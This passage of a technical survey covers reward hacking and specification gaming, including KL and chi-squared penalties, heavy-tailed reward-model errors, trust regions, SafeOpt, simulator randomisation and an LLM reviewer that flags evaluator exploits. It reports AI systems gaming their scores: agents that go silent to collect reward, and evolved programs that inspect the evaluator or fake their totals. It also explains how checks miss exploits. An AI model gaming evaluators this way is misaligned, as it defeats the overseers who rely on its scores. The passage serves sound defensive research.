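If errors have no upper limit, M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit can then fail completely. By their Theorem 1, if the base distribution of scores is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

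To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, keeping relative frequencies the same on each side of the threshold. Candidates above t score more than t, so they add roughly c or more to the average. The divergence is at most about

(c/t)·log((c/t)/P(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, P(U > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the magnitude of its logarithm grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore goes to zero as t rises. The table shows this for c = 10 and a power law with P(U > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1.

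| Threshold t | Share of returned candidates above t | Gain in average score | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

If the scores were standard normal, raising their average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats. By Theorem 2, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average of light-tailed quantities like this one, and that average returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models, which write a text one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text.

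Together, these results imply that when the score is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a search's average score can grow without limit while its average true value ends up no higher than that of the base distribution. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because with heavy-tailed scores Z is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum. If harm is also heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to it too, so even a tiny KL divergence is compatible with any amount of expected harm.

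The positive result, Theorem 4, states that if V and E are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the best penalised distribution goes to infinity as β goes to 0. The paper's proof assumes this conclusion in its last step, but a short argument works if the tails are thin enough for Z to be finite at every β, as normal tails are. The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(E/β). Since V and E are independent, weighting by exp(E/β) leaves the distribution of V unchanged, so the search selects for true value exactly as if the score had no error. For example, if V and E are standard normal, the average true value is 1/β.

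Exponential tails also count as light, but with them Z becomes infinite when β is small enough, and then no best distribution exists. The argument also fails if the errors depend on true value.

### A test of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the sampled scores looked light-tailed. But random samples contain few extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for strings with high Starling scores by repeatedly replacing tokens to raise the reward.

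The best string scored 2.24, but a chat model had only about an e^(−1340) probability of producing it. A model that returned the string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. With the same divergence, a search could always return answers that score in the original model's top 1 in 600,000. The KL penalty therefore works well against this exploit.

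The test does not show that KL penalties are safe for reward models in general. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, not proof. Theorem 4 also assumes that errors are independent of true value, and the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments make that doubtful. Kwa and colleagues mention that the scores could instead have fallen because the reward models in those experiments had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

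Heavy tails would not guarantee failure either, because the distributions in Theorem 1 are only one family among many that score highly, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues still expect problems under a fixed KL limit. They argue that once the average score is high, a model can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and that giving up some ordinary quality to stay within the limit lowers its score only slightly.

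### Imitations of trusted behaviour

A KL penalty also depends on what the base distribution contains. Designers might want to keep a system close to the behaviour of trusted people, but they usually have only a model that imitates those people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that keeping the system close to this model does not ensure that it stays close to the people.

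Suppose engineers never delete test files, but a model trained on their work gives this action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitation is nearly perfect by the usual measure, since the engineers' behaviour diverges from the model by only 0.001 nats. A search that always deletes the files diverges from the model by 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the engineers' behaviour is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator has to leave such openings. They analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives a higher prior probability to hypotheses that can be written as shorter programs.

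1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted people's behaviour well.
2. Construct a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before. From then on, it predicts actions that bring a nearly maximal score.
3. The variant needs a program only Δ bits longer, enough to describe the event, the score and a few other details. Its prior probability is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
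4. Past data cannot change this ratio, because both hypotheses have made identical predictions.
5. When the event occurs, a search can follow the variant at a single cost of about Δ bits.

If Δ is 20, the divergence is about 14 nats, however long the system then runs. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

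The experiment used the language model Mixtral as the base and trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the agent was allowed to diverge from the base model by 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens, it used most of that allowance at the start to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. Continuing the silence then added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

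GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind would have such a silent teacher. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from real conversations, because the natural log of 22,000 is about 10.

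Lengthening conversations without raising the total budget lowered the average divergence per token but did not make silence less frequent. A per-token limit can therefore be misleading. The experiment does not test the whole theory, because silence is a simple pattern in ordinary text regardless of how well it scores.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. When the resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, the system asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, any search within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the people it imitates. But nobody can compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen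 and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another proposal is to replace KL divergence with one that penalises rare candidates more heavily. The *chi-squared divergence* is

χ²(q‖p) = E_q[q(x)/p(x)] − 1.

It averages the ratio q/p over the returned candidates, while KL divergence averages its logarithm. The table compares them in the rare-bug example.

| Change in what the search returns | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
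|---|---|---|
| Honest scores rise by 1 on average | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| The bugged candidate comes up 1% of the time | 0.06 | 10 |
| The bugged candidate comes up every time | 11.5 | 99,999 |

Returning the bug-exploiting solution 1% of the time is a much smaller change under KL divergence than improving the scores of intended solutions by one standard deviation, but a much larger change under chi-squared divergence.

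Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that does not require independent errors or light tails. It needs only finite variances and a positive correlation r between score and true value under the base distribution. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average score and true value, each divided by its standard deviation under p. Then

ΔV ≥ (ΔU − √((1 − r²)·χ²))/r.

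The standardised score equals r times the standardised true value plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can rise by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), so any increase in the average score beyond that must come from true value.

This bound can be informative. In the rare-bug example, r is 0.998, and a quantilizer with q = 1% has a chi-squared divergence of 99. The bound then guarantees an expected true value of at least 2.05, compared with the actual 2.66. For q = 0.01%, it guarantees no improvement. But designers have to know r to use it, and an estimate from random candidates would probably miss the bug, as with the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule.

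For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the system visits each combination of state and action. A penalty on individual actions can miss the effect of small changes that add up. In their insulin-dosing task, slightly lower doses at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

The next table gives median true rewards from five training runs per method (higher is better). In the traffic task, the score was average speed, and a system without a penalty raised it by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway.

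| Task | Base behaviour | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

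Every penalty prevented the large losses. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a big difference only in the tomato task. For insulin dosing, nearly all of the gain came from penalising visited states instead of actions. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on visited states alone did better still, at −10.24. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which designers would not normally have.

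Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make a similar recommendation in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* for language models trained on a fixed set of human preferences. They argue that KL penalties are too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in a learned score. Their chi-squared method changes one line of direct preference optimisation, a common training method. With enough data, the resulting model does nearly as well as any alternative that the data cover well, and never much worse than the base model. This guarantee assumes that a hidden reward for each answer determines how often people prefer it. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general.

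Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the score and maximise the result under the worst of them. This leads to the bound

ΔV ≥ r·ΔU − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − ΔU²).

It raises the guarantee for the 1% quantilizer only from 2.05 to 2.07. The difference is larger when the correlation is weak. With r = 0.5 and the same ΔU and χ², the largest possible loss of true value is 7.0 standard deviations, compared with 11.9 under Laidlaw and colleagues' bound.

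Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, and higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it trains for exactly that criterion. Their analysis also shows that if the base behaviour never visits some state, the correlation does not constrain rewards there, and the worst case is arbitrarily bad.

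### Exploits that are already common

A search can find an exploit without moving far from the base distribution if the exploit is already common there. Wahi gives an example with three outputs, each with a base probability of one third. All three have an actual value of 0, but the second receives a score of 1. A search that returns them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.280 nats from the base and returns the second output less often than the base does. A search with probabilities of 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267 is only 0.013 nats away but returns it more often.

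Wahi also works through a case with five outputs and two faulty scores.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The base distribution has an average true value of 0.3085. Score A overrates two rare outputs. When the search optimises score A with a KL penalty, weakening the penalty first raises the average true value to about 0.666 and then lowers it, reaching 0.398 at β = 0.05, which is still above the base value. At that point the search is 2.7 nats from the base distribution.

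Score B is too high for the most common output, so the true value falls from the start. At β = 0.05 it is about 0.095, although the search is less than 0.5 nats from the base. Always returning output a would put the search only 0.69 nats from the base, while always returning e would put it 5.3 nats away. A KL limit of 1 nat would therefore rule out complete exploitation of score A but not of score B.

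Restricting the kind of change does not necessarily help. Wahi also roughly models prompt changes as a family of distributions with a single adjustable parameter. With score B, the best-scoring member of this family has a true value of only 0.042.

An engineer could catch this fault by judging ordinary outputs, since half of them are output a. Score B is also negatively correlated with true value under the base distribution, so Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to it. Distance penalties work best against rare exploits, while tests on ordinary candidates reveal common ones.

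### Trust regions

Engineers can also limit the distance between a new candidate and ones they have already tested. For prompts, the size of an edit can be a poor measure of that distance. Wahi notes that adding one line to a prompt can greatly change a language model's behaviour, while a long addition may hardly affect it.

A *trust region* is a part of the candidate space, usually around the best candidate so far, in which a search relies on its surrogate. In TuRBO, a Bayesian optimisation method that David Eriksson and colleagues published in 2019, the trust region is a box. TuRBO proposes candidates only inside the box and runs the real evaluation on them. The box moves with the best result, grows after several successive improvements and shrinks after several failures.

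In the leg-length example, the engineers fitted their straight-line surrogate to lengths between 0 and 1. Suppose the box extends 0.5 on either side of the best tested length, 1. At 1.5, the line predicts a score of 7.7, but the real score is 6.75. If the updated model keeps predicting the highest score for the longest legs in the box, the search next tests 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The score falls at 3.5, so the search stays near the best length, 3.

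TuRBO searches within a box around the best solution found so far. This works if the surrogate is reasonably accurate inside the box and real evaluations can correct its errors. But the box limits only each step, so a series of small improvements can take the search far from known solutions. If the evaluation itself has a bug, the box moves towards solutions with inflated scores. Eriksson and colleagues designed TuRBO to make searches with many variables more efficient, not to prevent exploits. Fixing the box in place would limit how far the search could go, but it would also limit the possible improvement.

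### Distance from past designs

If no further evaluations are possible, a search can penalise designs that lie far from the existing data. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SPADE, which measures the distance R from a design to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the dataset. A large R means that the data are sparse around that design.

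SPADE's surrogate is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible scores for a given design. Repeated samples provide a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training adds two penalties to the usual loss:

- one if μ exceeds the average score of the neighbours by more than 0.02·log R
- one if σ is less than 0.02 + 0.005·log R.

An evolutionary search then maximises the lower confidence bound μ − σ, starting from the best designs in the data.

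Yang and colleagues relate the method to Bayes' rule by showing that subtracting a penalty proportional to log R from μ is approximately the same as adding a bonus for designs in dense regions. The training loss, however, lets μ exceed the neighbours' average by more as distance increases, so that part of the loss becomes more lenient away from the data. According to the published pseudo-code, training also applies both penalties only to designs in the dataset. How conservative the surrogate's predictions are for unfamiliar designs therefore depends on how it generalises. Yang and colleagues describe the theory as motivation, not as a direct justification of the full algorithm.

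They compared SPADE with 23 other methods on six tasks. SPADE had the best mean rank, 2.8, followed by Dao and colleagues' ROOT with 5.0. Conservative objective models had a mean rank of 15.3. The next table shows how much the distance penalty contributed. A score of 1 corresponds to the best design in the full dataset, part of which was withheld from the methods.

| Task | Best design in the training data | SPADE without the distance penalty | SPADE |
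|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 0.399 | 0.538 | 0.546 |
| Robot ant | 0.565 | 0.952 | 0.978 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| Training data for a language model | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.019 |
| DNA of length 8 | 0.439 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| DNA of length 10 | 0.511 | 0.895 | 0.915 |

The penalty improved the score on every task, but only by 0.008 to 0.04, and for superconductors and language-model data the gain was smaller than the standard error. This is modest evidence that the penalty helps to find good designs. Each score is for the best of 128 proposed designs, so the results do not show how many bad designs the penalty prevents.

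### Expanding from safe designs

Sometimes even testing a bad candidate is unacceptable, for instance if it could crash a drone. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with at least one candidate known to be safe and tests a new one only after establishing that it is safe. In the original version, a candidate is safe if its score is at least a threshold h.

SafeOpt assumes that the score cannot change by more than L per unit of distance. If a tested candidate scores at least l, every candidate within a distance of (l − h)/L must score at least h, the safety threshold, and so joins the safe set. From this set, SafeOpt tests the candidates that might be the best or might enlarge the set, starting with those whose scores are most uncertain.

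Suppose a leg length is safe if it scores at least 2, and L is 6. The engineers know that length 1 scores 5, so every length up to 1 + (5 − 2)/6 = 1.5 is safe. A test at 1.5 scores 6.75 and extends the known safe range to 2.29. A test at 2.29 extends it to 3.37, which includes the best length.

With high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe candidate and eventually comes close to the best candidate it can reach through safe ones. These guarantees require a correct value of L, a suitable statistical model of the score and well-behaved measurement noise. If the engineers set L to 3, for example, SafeOpt would certify length 6 as safe after testing length 5, because length 5 scores 5, but length 6 scores 0.

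Bugs can easily break the smoothness assumption. In the soft-robot simulator, removing a single cube changed the time step, so two almost identical bodies could behave very differently. SafeOpt also avoids only low measured scores, so it would count a vibrating robot with a high but inflated score as safe. Later versions can measure safety separately from the score, but they also depend on accurate measurements.

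### Good solutions far from the data

Limits on distance from known solutions also exclude good solutions that are unlike them. A KL penalty gives two candidates the same probability if they have the same score and the same base probability, even if one is an excellent design and the other an exploit. SafeOpt cannot reach a better group of designs if unsafe designs lie between that group and the starting point. A penalty on unusual gaits might have kept Cully's team from finding that their robot could walk on its elbows.

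Dao and colleagues note that data from past designs often contain no information about where the best designs lie, so they may give little help in finding them. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit on their cautious imitator, which they expect to perform somewhat above human level but below the best possible.

Yang and colleagues' results for the robot ant suggest how much such a limit might lower scores. CMA-ES, applied to a learned surrogate without a distance penalty, averaged 1.561, well above SPADE's 0.978, but with a standard error of 0.896 over eight runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this average to a few outliers. These could be much better bodies than any in the dataset or bodies that exploited a simulator fault, and their distance from the data would not show which.

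## Constraints, perturbed evaluations and independent checks

A limit on how far candidates can be from past data excludes excellent designs as well as exploits if both are beyond that limit. Designers who can state what makes a candidate unacceptable, or who have a second way to test it, can reject exploits and still let the search explore unfamiliar designs.

### Penalties and hard limits

In the earlier robot example, speed x₁ and durability x₂ can add up to at most 10, and a search for speed alone ends at (10, 0). Suppose the designers now want a durability of at least 4. They can subtract w points from a design's score for each unit of durability below 4, or reject every design that falls short.

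With the penalty, the design (6, 4) scores 6 and the design (10, 0) scores 10 − 4w. The fragile design wins 6.4 to 6 if w is 0.9, but loses 5.6 to 6 if w is 1.1. Below w = 1, giving up a unit of durability adds more to the score through speed than the penalty subtracts, so the search gives up all of it. A bug can make even a large weight too small. If the simulator wrongly reported a speed of 1,000 for some design with no durability, w would have to be above 248.5.

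A penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall has a different weakness. A shortfall of s adds s to the speed and subtracts w·s² from the score, so the score is highest when the shortfall is 1/(2w). With w = 5, the shortfall is 0.1 and the search returns a durability of 3.9. A larger weight makes the shortfall smaller but never zero.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for users of AlphaEvolve, warns that the system may find it can score higher by ignoring a penalty. It recommends giving the penalty a much larger weight and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that programs that break the rule are invalid regardless of score. This statement may make violations rarer because the language model reads it, but it doesn't affect the ranking, so a program that breaks the rule can still come first. For forbidden code, the page recommends that the evaluator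 return None instead of a score, which excludes the program however well it performs.

Rejecting a solution is equivalent to giving it a penalty larger than the whole range of possible scores. If scores run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 has the same effect, unless a bug can produce a score of 1,000.

Rejecting unacceptable candidates gives the search no direction. About 36% of random robots within the weight limit have a durability of at least 4. With ten independent requirements as strict as this one, only about one random design in 27,000 would pass, and a search that discarded the rest would have no information about which of them came close. A rank-based search such as CMA-ES can avoid this by placing every acceptable candidate above every unacceptable one and ordering the unacceptable ones by how badly they fail. This gives the search a direction, and no score is high enough to offset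 a violation.

Hard limits also help when a score has several parts. Google Cloud warns that if the score is a weighted sum of sub-scores, AlphaEvolve may raise one and ignore the others. It suggests lowering the weight of that sub-score, and says finding good weights may take two or three trial runs. For the robot, no weights would work, because even slightly unequal weights lead to one of the two extremes, and equal weights make every design that uses the full 10 units tie. Setting a minimum for durability leads directly to (6, 4), which has a true value of 4.45, close to the best possible 4.47.

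### Faults that nobody has described

A constraint excludes only the unintended solutions it describes. Google Cloud recommends several checks on evolved programs, and exploits found in earlier searches suggest what each check would catch.

| Check | Would probably catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reject code containing listed names such as sys, inspect or eval | The program that searched the call stack for an evaluator | The custom list that reports a false length |
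| Compare the code outside the editable block with the original | The KV-cache exploit in code marked as off limits | The same edit inside the editable block |
| Run the program twice on one input and compare the outputs | A program that relies on lucky random numbers | A program that gives the same wrong answer twice |
| Look for runs that finish in microseconds | A program with the answer written into it | The same program with a delay added |

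Each of these rules targets a particular trick, but a rule about the result can cover tricks that nobody has thought of. In the KV-cache experiments, a limit on how many entries a program may return would have rejected every program that kept the whole cache, however it did so. In the transaction-scheduling task, a test that all 300 transactions appear in the schedule would have rejected every program that skipped some. The designers still have to think of the property to check and measure it correctly.

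Measuring durability correctly is harder than it looks, because the search tends to end exactly on the limit, where errors in the constraint matter. At (6, 4) the robot has no durability to spare. If the simulator overestimates the durability of some designs by 0.2, those designs can be 0.2 units faster and still pass, so the search will favour them.

Google Cloud also suggests keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see. This should reduce the number of exploits that depend on details of the evaluator. It would not have prevented the KV-cache exploit, which required only deleting five characters from the program itself.

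### Scoring candidates under varied conditions

Many exploits work only under particular conditions. Designers can remove some of them without knowing what they are by testing each candidate m times under different conditions ω₁, …, ω_m, such as different time steps, amounts of friction or inputs. They can then use the average result or the worst one:

(1/m) Σ U(x, ωᵢ) or min U(x, ωᵢ).

The table shows distances for four robot bodies in five versions of a simulator.

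| Body | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallops | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Exploits a small flaw in version 1 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Exploits a large flaw in version 1 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Exploits a flaw in every version | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Averaging scores across the five versions ranks the galloping body above the one that exploits the small flaw, but below the one that exploits the large flaw. An exploit that scores B in a fraction f of the conditions and zero in the rest averages f·B, so a large enough B can make up for any number of failures. Ranking bodies by their worst score puts the galloping body ahead of both bodies that exploit flaws in version 1. Neither rule excludes the last body, because it outscores the galloping one in all five versions.

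The worst-case rule removes exploits more reliably when they work in fewer conditions. An exploit that works in half of all conditions has about a one in a thousand chance of working in all ten conditions chosen at random, while one that works in 95% of conditions has a 60% chance. The rule also requires m evaluations per candidate, and a body that uses no exploit but falls over in one of five versions of the simulator gets no credit for the other four. If the score in every version measures only speed and not durability, a fragile robot scores as well as before.

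### Jakobi's minimal simulations

If a simulator adds random noise to every test, solutions can come to depend on that noise. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, which had to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. For each task they ran five searches without noise, five with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five with twice as much. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and judged by eye how well its behaviour matched the simulation. The match was very good for controllers evolved with realistic noise. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) reports that some controllers evolved with twice as much noise depended on it, doing well in every simulated trial but failing badly on the real robot.

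Jakobi's remedy is to change the conditions between trials and score each controller on several trials. Some simulator features model what the controller needs to do its task, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. These should vary slightly from trial to trial, by roughly as much as the designer thinks the model could be wrong. Features that the simulator needs in order to run, but that have no counterpart in reality, should vary so much that no controller can score well by relying on them.

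Jakobi tried this on a task that requires memory. A Khepera robot drives along a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and at a T-junction has to turn to the side where the light was. The simulator represented the T-junction with two straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it to the middle of the second, facing a wall. This left a continuous wall behind the simulated robot, where a real maze has the opening it came through, so Jakobi made the sensor readings for that stretch of wall high in some trials and low or random in others. The corridors were between 13 and 23 cm wide, the robot started up to 22.5° off course, and each trial had its own random error in the wheel speeds. The score was the average over ten trials of the distance travelled, plus 100 points for a correct turn.

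The search took about 1,000 generations and four hours. The same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then loaded a typical network onto the Khepera. The robot turned the right way in all 60 trials, 20 of them in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

In a second experiment, a robot with a camera had to drive towards a white triangle rather than a white square while lamps above it flashed on and off. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, the simulator specified only that the black walls had values up to 13 and the shapes 14 or 15, while the floor and ceiling could have any value. One evolved controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers that other searches had evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jakobi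 also changed the design of the networks, and repeated runs with the old design had failed to produce a reliable controller in the varied simulator.

These results are impressive for such crude simulators, but the real trials tested only one controller per task. They show that those two controllers were reliable, but they don't measure how often the method produces reliable controllers.

Jakobi's method is an early version of what robotics researchers now call *domain randomisation*, which is training controllers in simulators with randomly varied physics, lighting or surfaces. Identifying the filler is the hardest part of the method and its main weakness, as Jakobi points out, because much of the filler arises by accident. If he had overlooked the wall behind the robot, a controller could have used it to steer. He also warns that if the variation is too large, no reliable controller will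 evolve. Pinville, Koos and colleagues, in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, add that success in the few environments used for scoring does not guarantee success in different ones.

This method conflicts somewhat with Google Cloud's advice to evaluate programs with fixed random seeds. If each candidate draws its own conditions, the search favours candidates that drew easy ones, which is the optimiser's curse. Fixed seeds prevent this by giving every candidate the same conditions, but the search can then adapt to those conditions specifically. A compromise is to draw new conditions for each generation and use them for all candidates within it. Jakobi's maze experiment retested both parents whenever they produced offspring, so a lucky score did not last.

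### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Varying a simulator works only for features that someone thought to vary. The *transferability approach* relies on tests on the real device instead. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a function that estimates, from a description of a solution, how well its simulated result would match reality. The function can be learned from a few real tests, and the search then looks for solutions that score well in simulation and are likely to have been simulated accurately.

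Suppose the engineers build one galloping body and one vibrating body, and only the galloping one travels about as far as the simulator predicted. The function learns that simulated results for vibrating bodies are unreliable, and the search moves away from those bodies. Unlike the constraints in the table above, this can work even if nobody has found the bug in the time steps.

The function is a surrogate, though, fitted to few examples, and it can separate good bodies from bad ones only if their descriptions differ in a relevant way. If the description listed only size and weight, the function might not distinguish a vibrating body from a galloping one. A search could also find a body for which the function wrongly predicts a good match. Further real tests can correct such mistakes, but they still measure distance, not durability.

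### How much an independent check is worth

If real tests are too expensive, a second simulator may work instead. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) used two simulators to evolve whole-body movements for the Nao, a humanoid robot. A movement that exploits a collision bug in one simulator should gain nothing from it in another, unless both have the same bug.

The rare-bug example, in which one candidate in 100,000 has a very high score but no value, shows how much such a check could add. If a check accepts every bug-free candidate and only 1% of the bugged ones, the share of candidates that are bugged and pass falls to p = 1 in 10 million. When n candidates are sampled, the expected true value of the highest-scoring one that passes is the chance that no bugged candidate passes, (1 − p)ⁿ, times the average highest score among bug-free candidates.

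| | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Bugged candidates that pass | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Best number of draws | just under 7,000 | about 440,000 |
| Chance of returning a bugged candidate | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Expected true value | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The search can compare about 65 times as many candidates before the expected true value falls, and ends up about one point better. With ten million draws, however, the chance of returning a bugged candidate is again 63%, and the expected true value has fallen to about 2.

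Random false alarms do little harm. A check that wrongly rejected 10% of legitimate candidates at random would have the same effect as 10% fewer draws, a loss of about 0.02 points here. A check that rejected unusual candidates could do far more harm, because the best candidates are often unusual, like the robot that walks on its elbows.

A second check helps more when its mistakes are less related to those of the first. If each check lets through 1% of exploits and their mistakes are unrelated, only one exploit in 10,000 passes both. If the second check accepts half of the exploits that the first one missed, one in 200 passes both, so adding the second check only halves the number that get through. Two language models with similar training, or two test suites by the same engineer, could easily be closer to the second case, for the same reason that surrogates in an ensemble share mistakes.

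### A reviewer inside the search

A check can run at the end of a search or, as in Vesper, during it. Vesper is the program-search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026). After a program gets its score, a second language-model agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits cannot become parents of new programs.

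The test task was to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps to maximise the sum of their radii. The best total known from human work is 2.634. Each condition had two runs with the same token budget, and in some of them the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The reviewer was always GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the cheaper of the two models that wrote programs.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Reviewer | Programs per run | Flagged per run | Best valid total |
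|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | yes | yes | 568 | 92 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | no | yes | 338 | 26 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

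The reviewer clearly stopped some exploits. GPT-5.2-codex produced programs with reported totals above ten billion when there was no reviewer, but no impossible total got through in any of the four runs that had one.

The paper claims that the reviewer improved the search for GPT-5.2-codex, but in the table the best total is the same with and without the reviewer in one comparison, and lower with it in the other. Reviewing used tokens, so the runs with a reviewer produced about a quarter fewer programs. In the runs without one, the researchers dropped totals above 3 before reporting the best. This cut-off removes only impossible totals. For a given total, the circles take up the least area when they are all the same size, and even then a total above √(26/π), or about 2.88, would need more area than the square has.

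For this task, one line of code would have caught the conspicuous exploits. A reviewer is more useful against an exploit with a plausible total, such as 2.64, or on tasks where nobody knows the highest possible score. But the paper does not report how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many valid programs it rejected, both of which a designer would need to know.

The strong results of the unreviewed runs are also surprising, given the argument that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. The selection rule may explain them, because Vesper kept five separate populations and took 30% of parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs, so programs without exploits continued to have offspring. The valid record may also have come before the first exploit. Two runs per condition are too few to determine the cause.

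The paper concludes that more capable models produce more exploits, since the reviewer flagged none of the smaller model's programs. The smaller model was also the reviewer, so it might have missed its own exploits. However, its unreviewed runs contained no impossible totals either, which supports the paper's conclusion. Results from two models on one task are still weak evidence for a general trend.

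### Why repeated use weakens a check

If the search rejects every candidate that fails a check, it is in effect maximising a new score, which equals U for candidates that pass and is lower than any passing score for those that fail. The new score has fewer faults than U, but the search now selects for candidates that exploit the remaining faults.

The Vesper figures show that a small miss rate can add up quickly. Suppose all the flagged programs were exploits and a reviewer misses 1% of exploits at random. A run with 26 exploits then has a 23% chance of letting at least one through, and a run with 92 has a 60% chance. Even one matters if it reports a total of ten billion. The same 1% miss rate looked much safer in the rare-bug calculation because exploits were so rare there.

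Misses are often systematic. If a reviewer never recognises some kind of exploit, the first program that uses it passes, ranks first and becomes a parent, and its offspring pass as well. Even if that kind made up only 1% of exploits at the start, programs that use it can soon make up most of the population. Ofria's replicating programs adapted to his test in a similar way.

Keeping the check out of the search avoids most of this. Google Cloud recommends testing the winners on held-out data after an AlphaEvolve experiment. If nobody used those data to choose the winners, the held-out scores are free of the optimiser's curse, so an engineer can compare them with the original scores to see how much was luck. The held-out scores are still wrong if both evaluations have the same bug.

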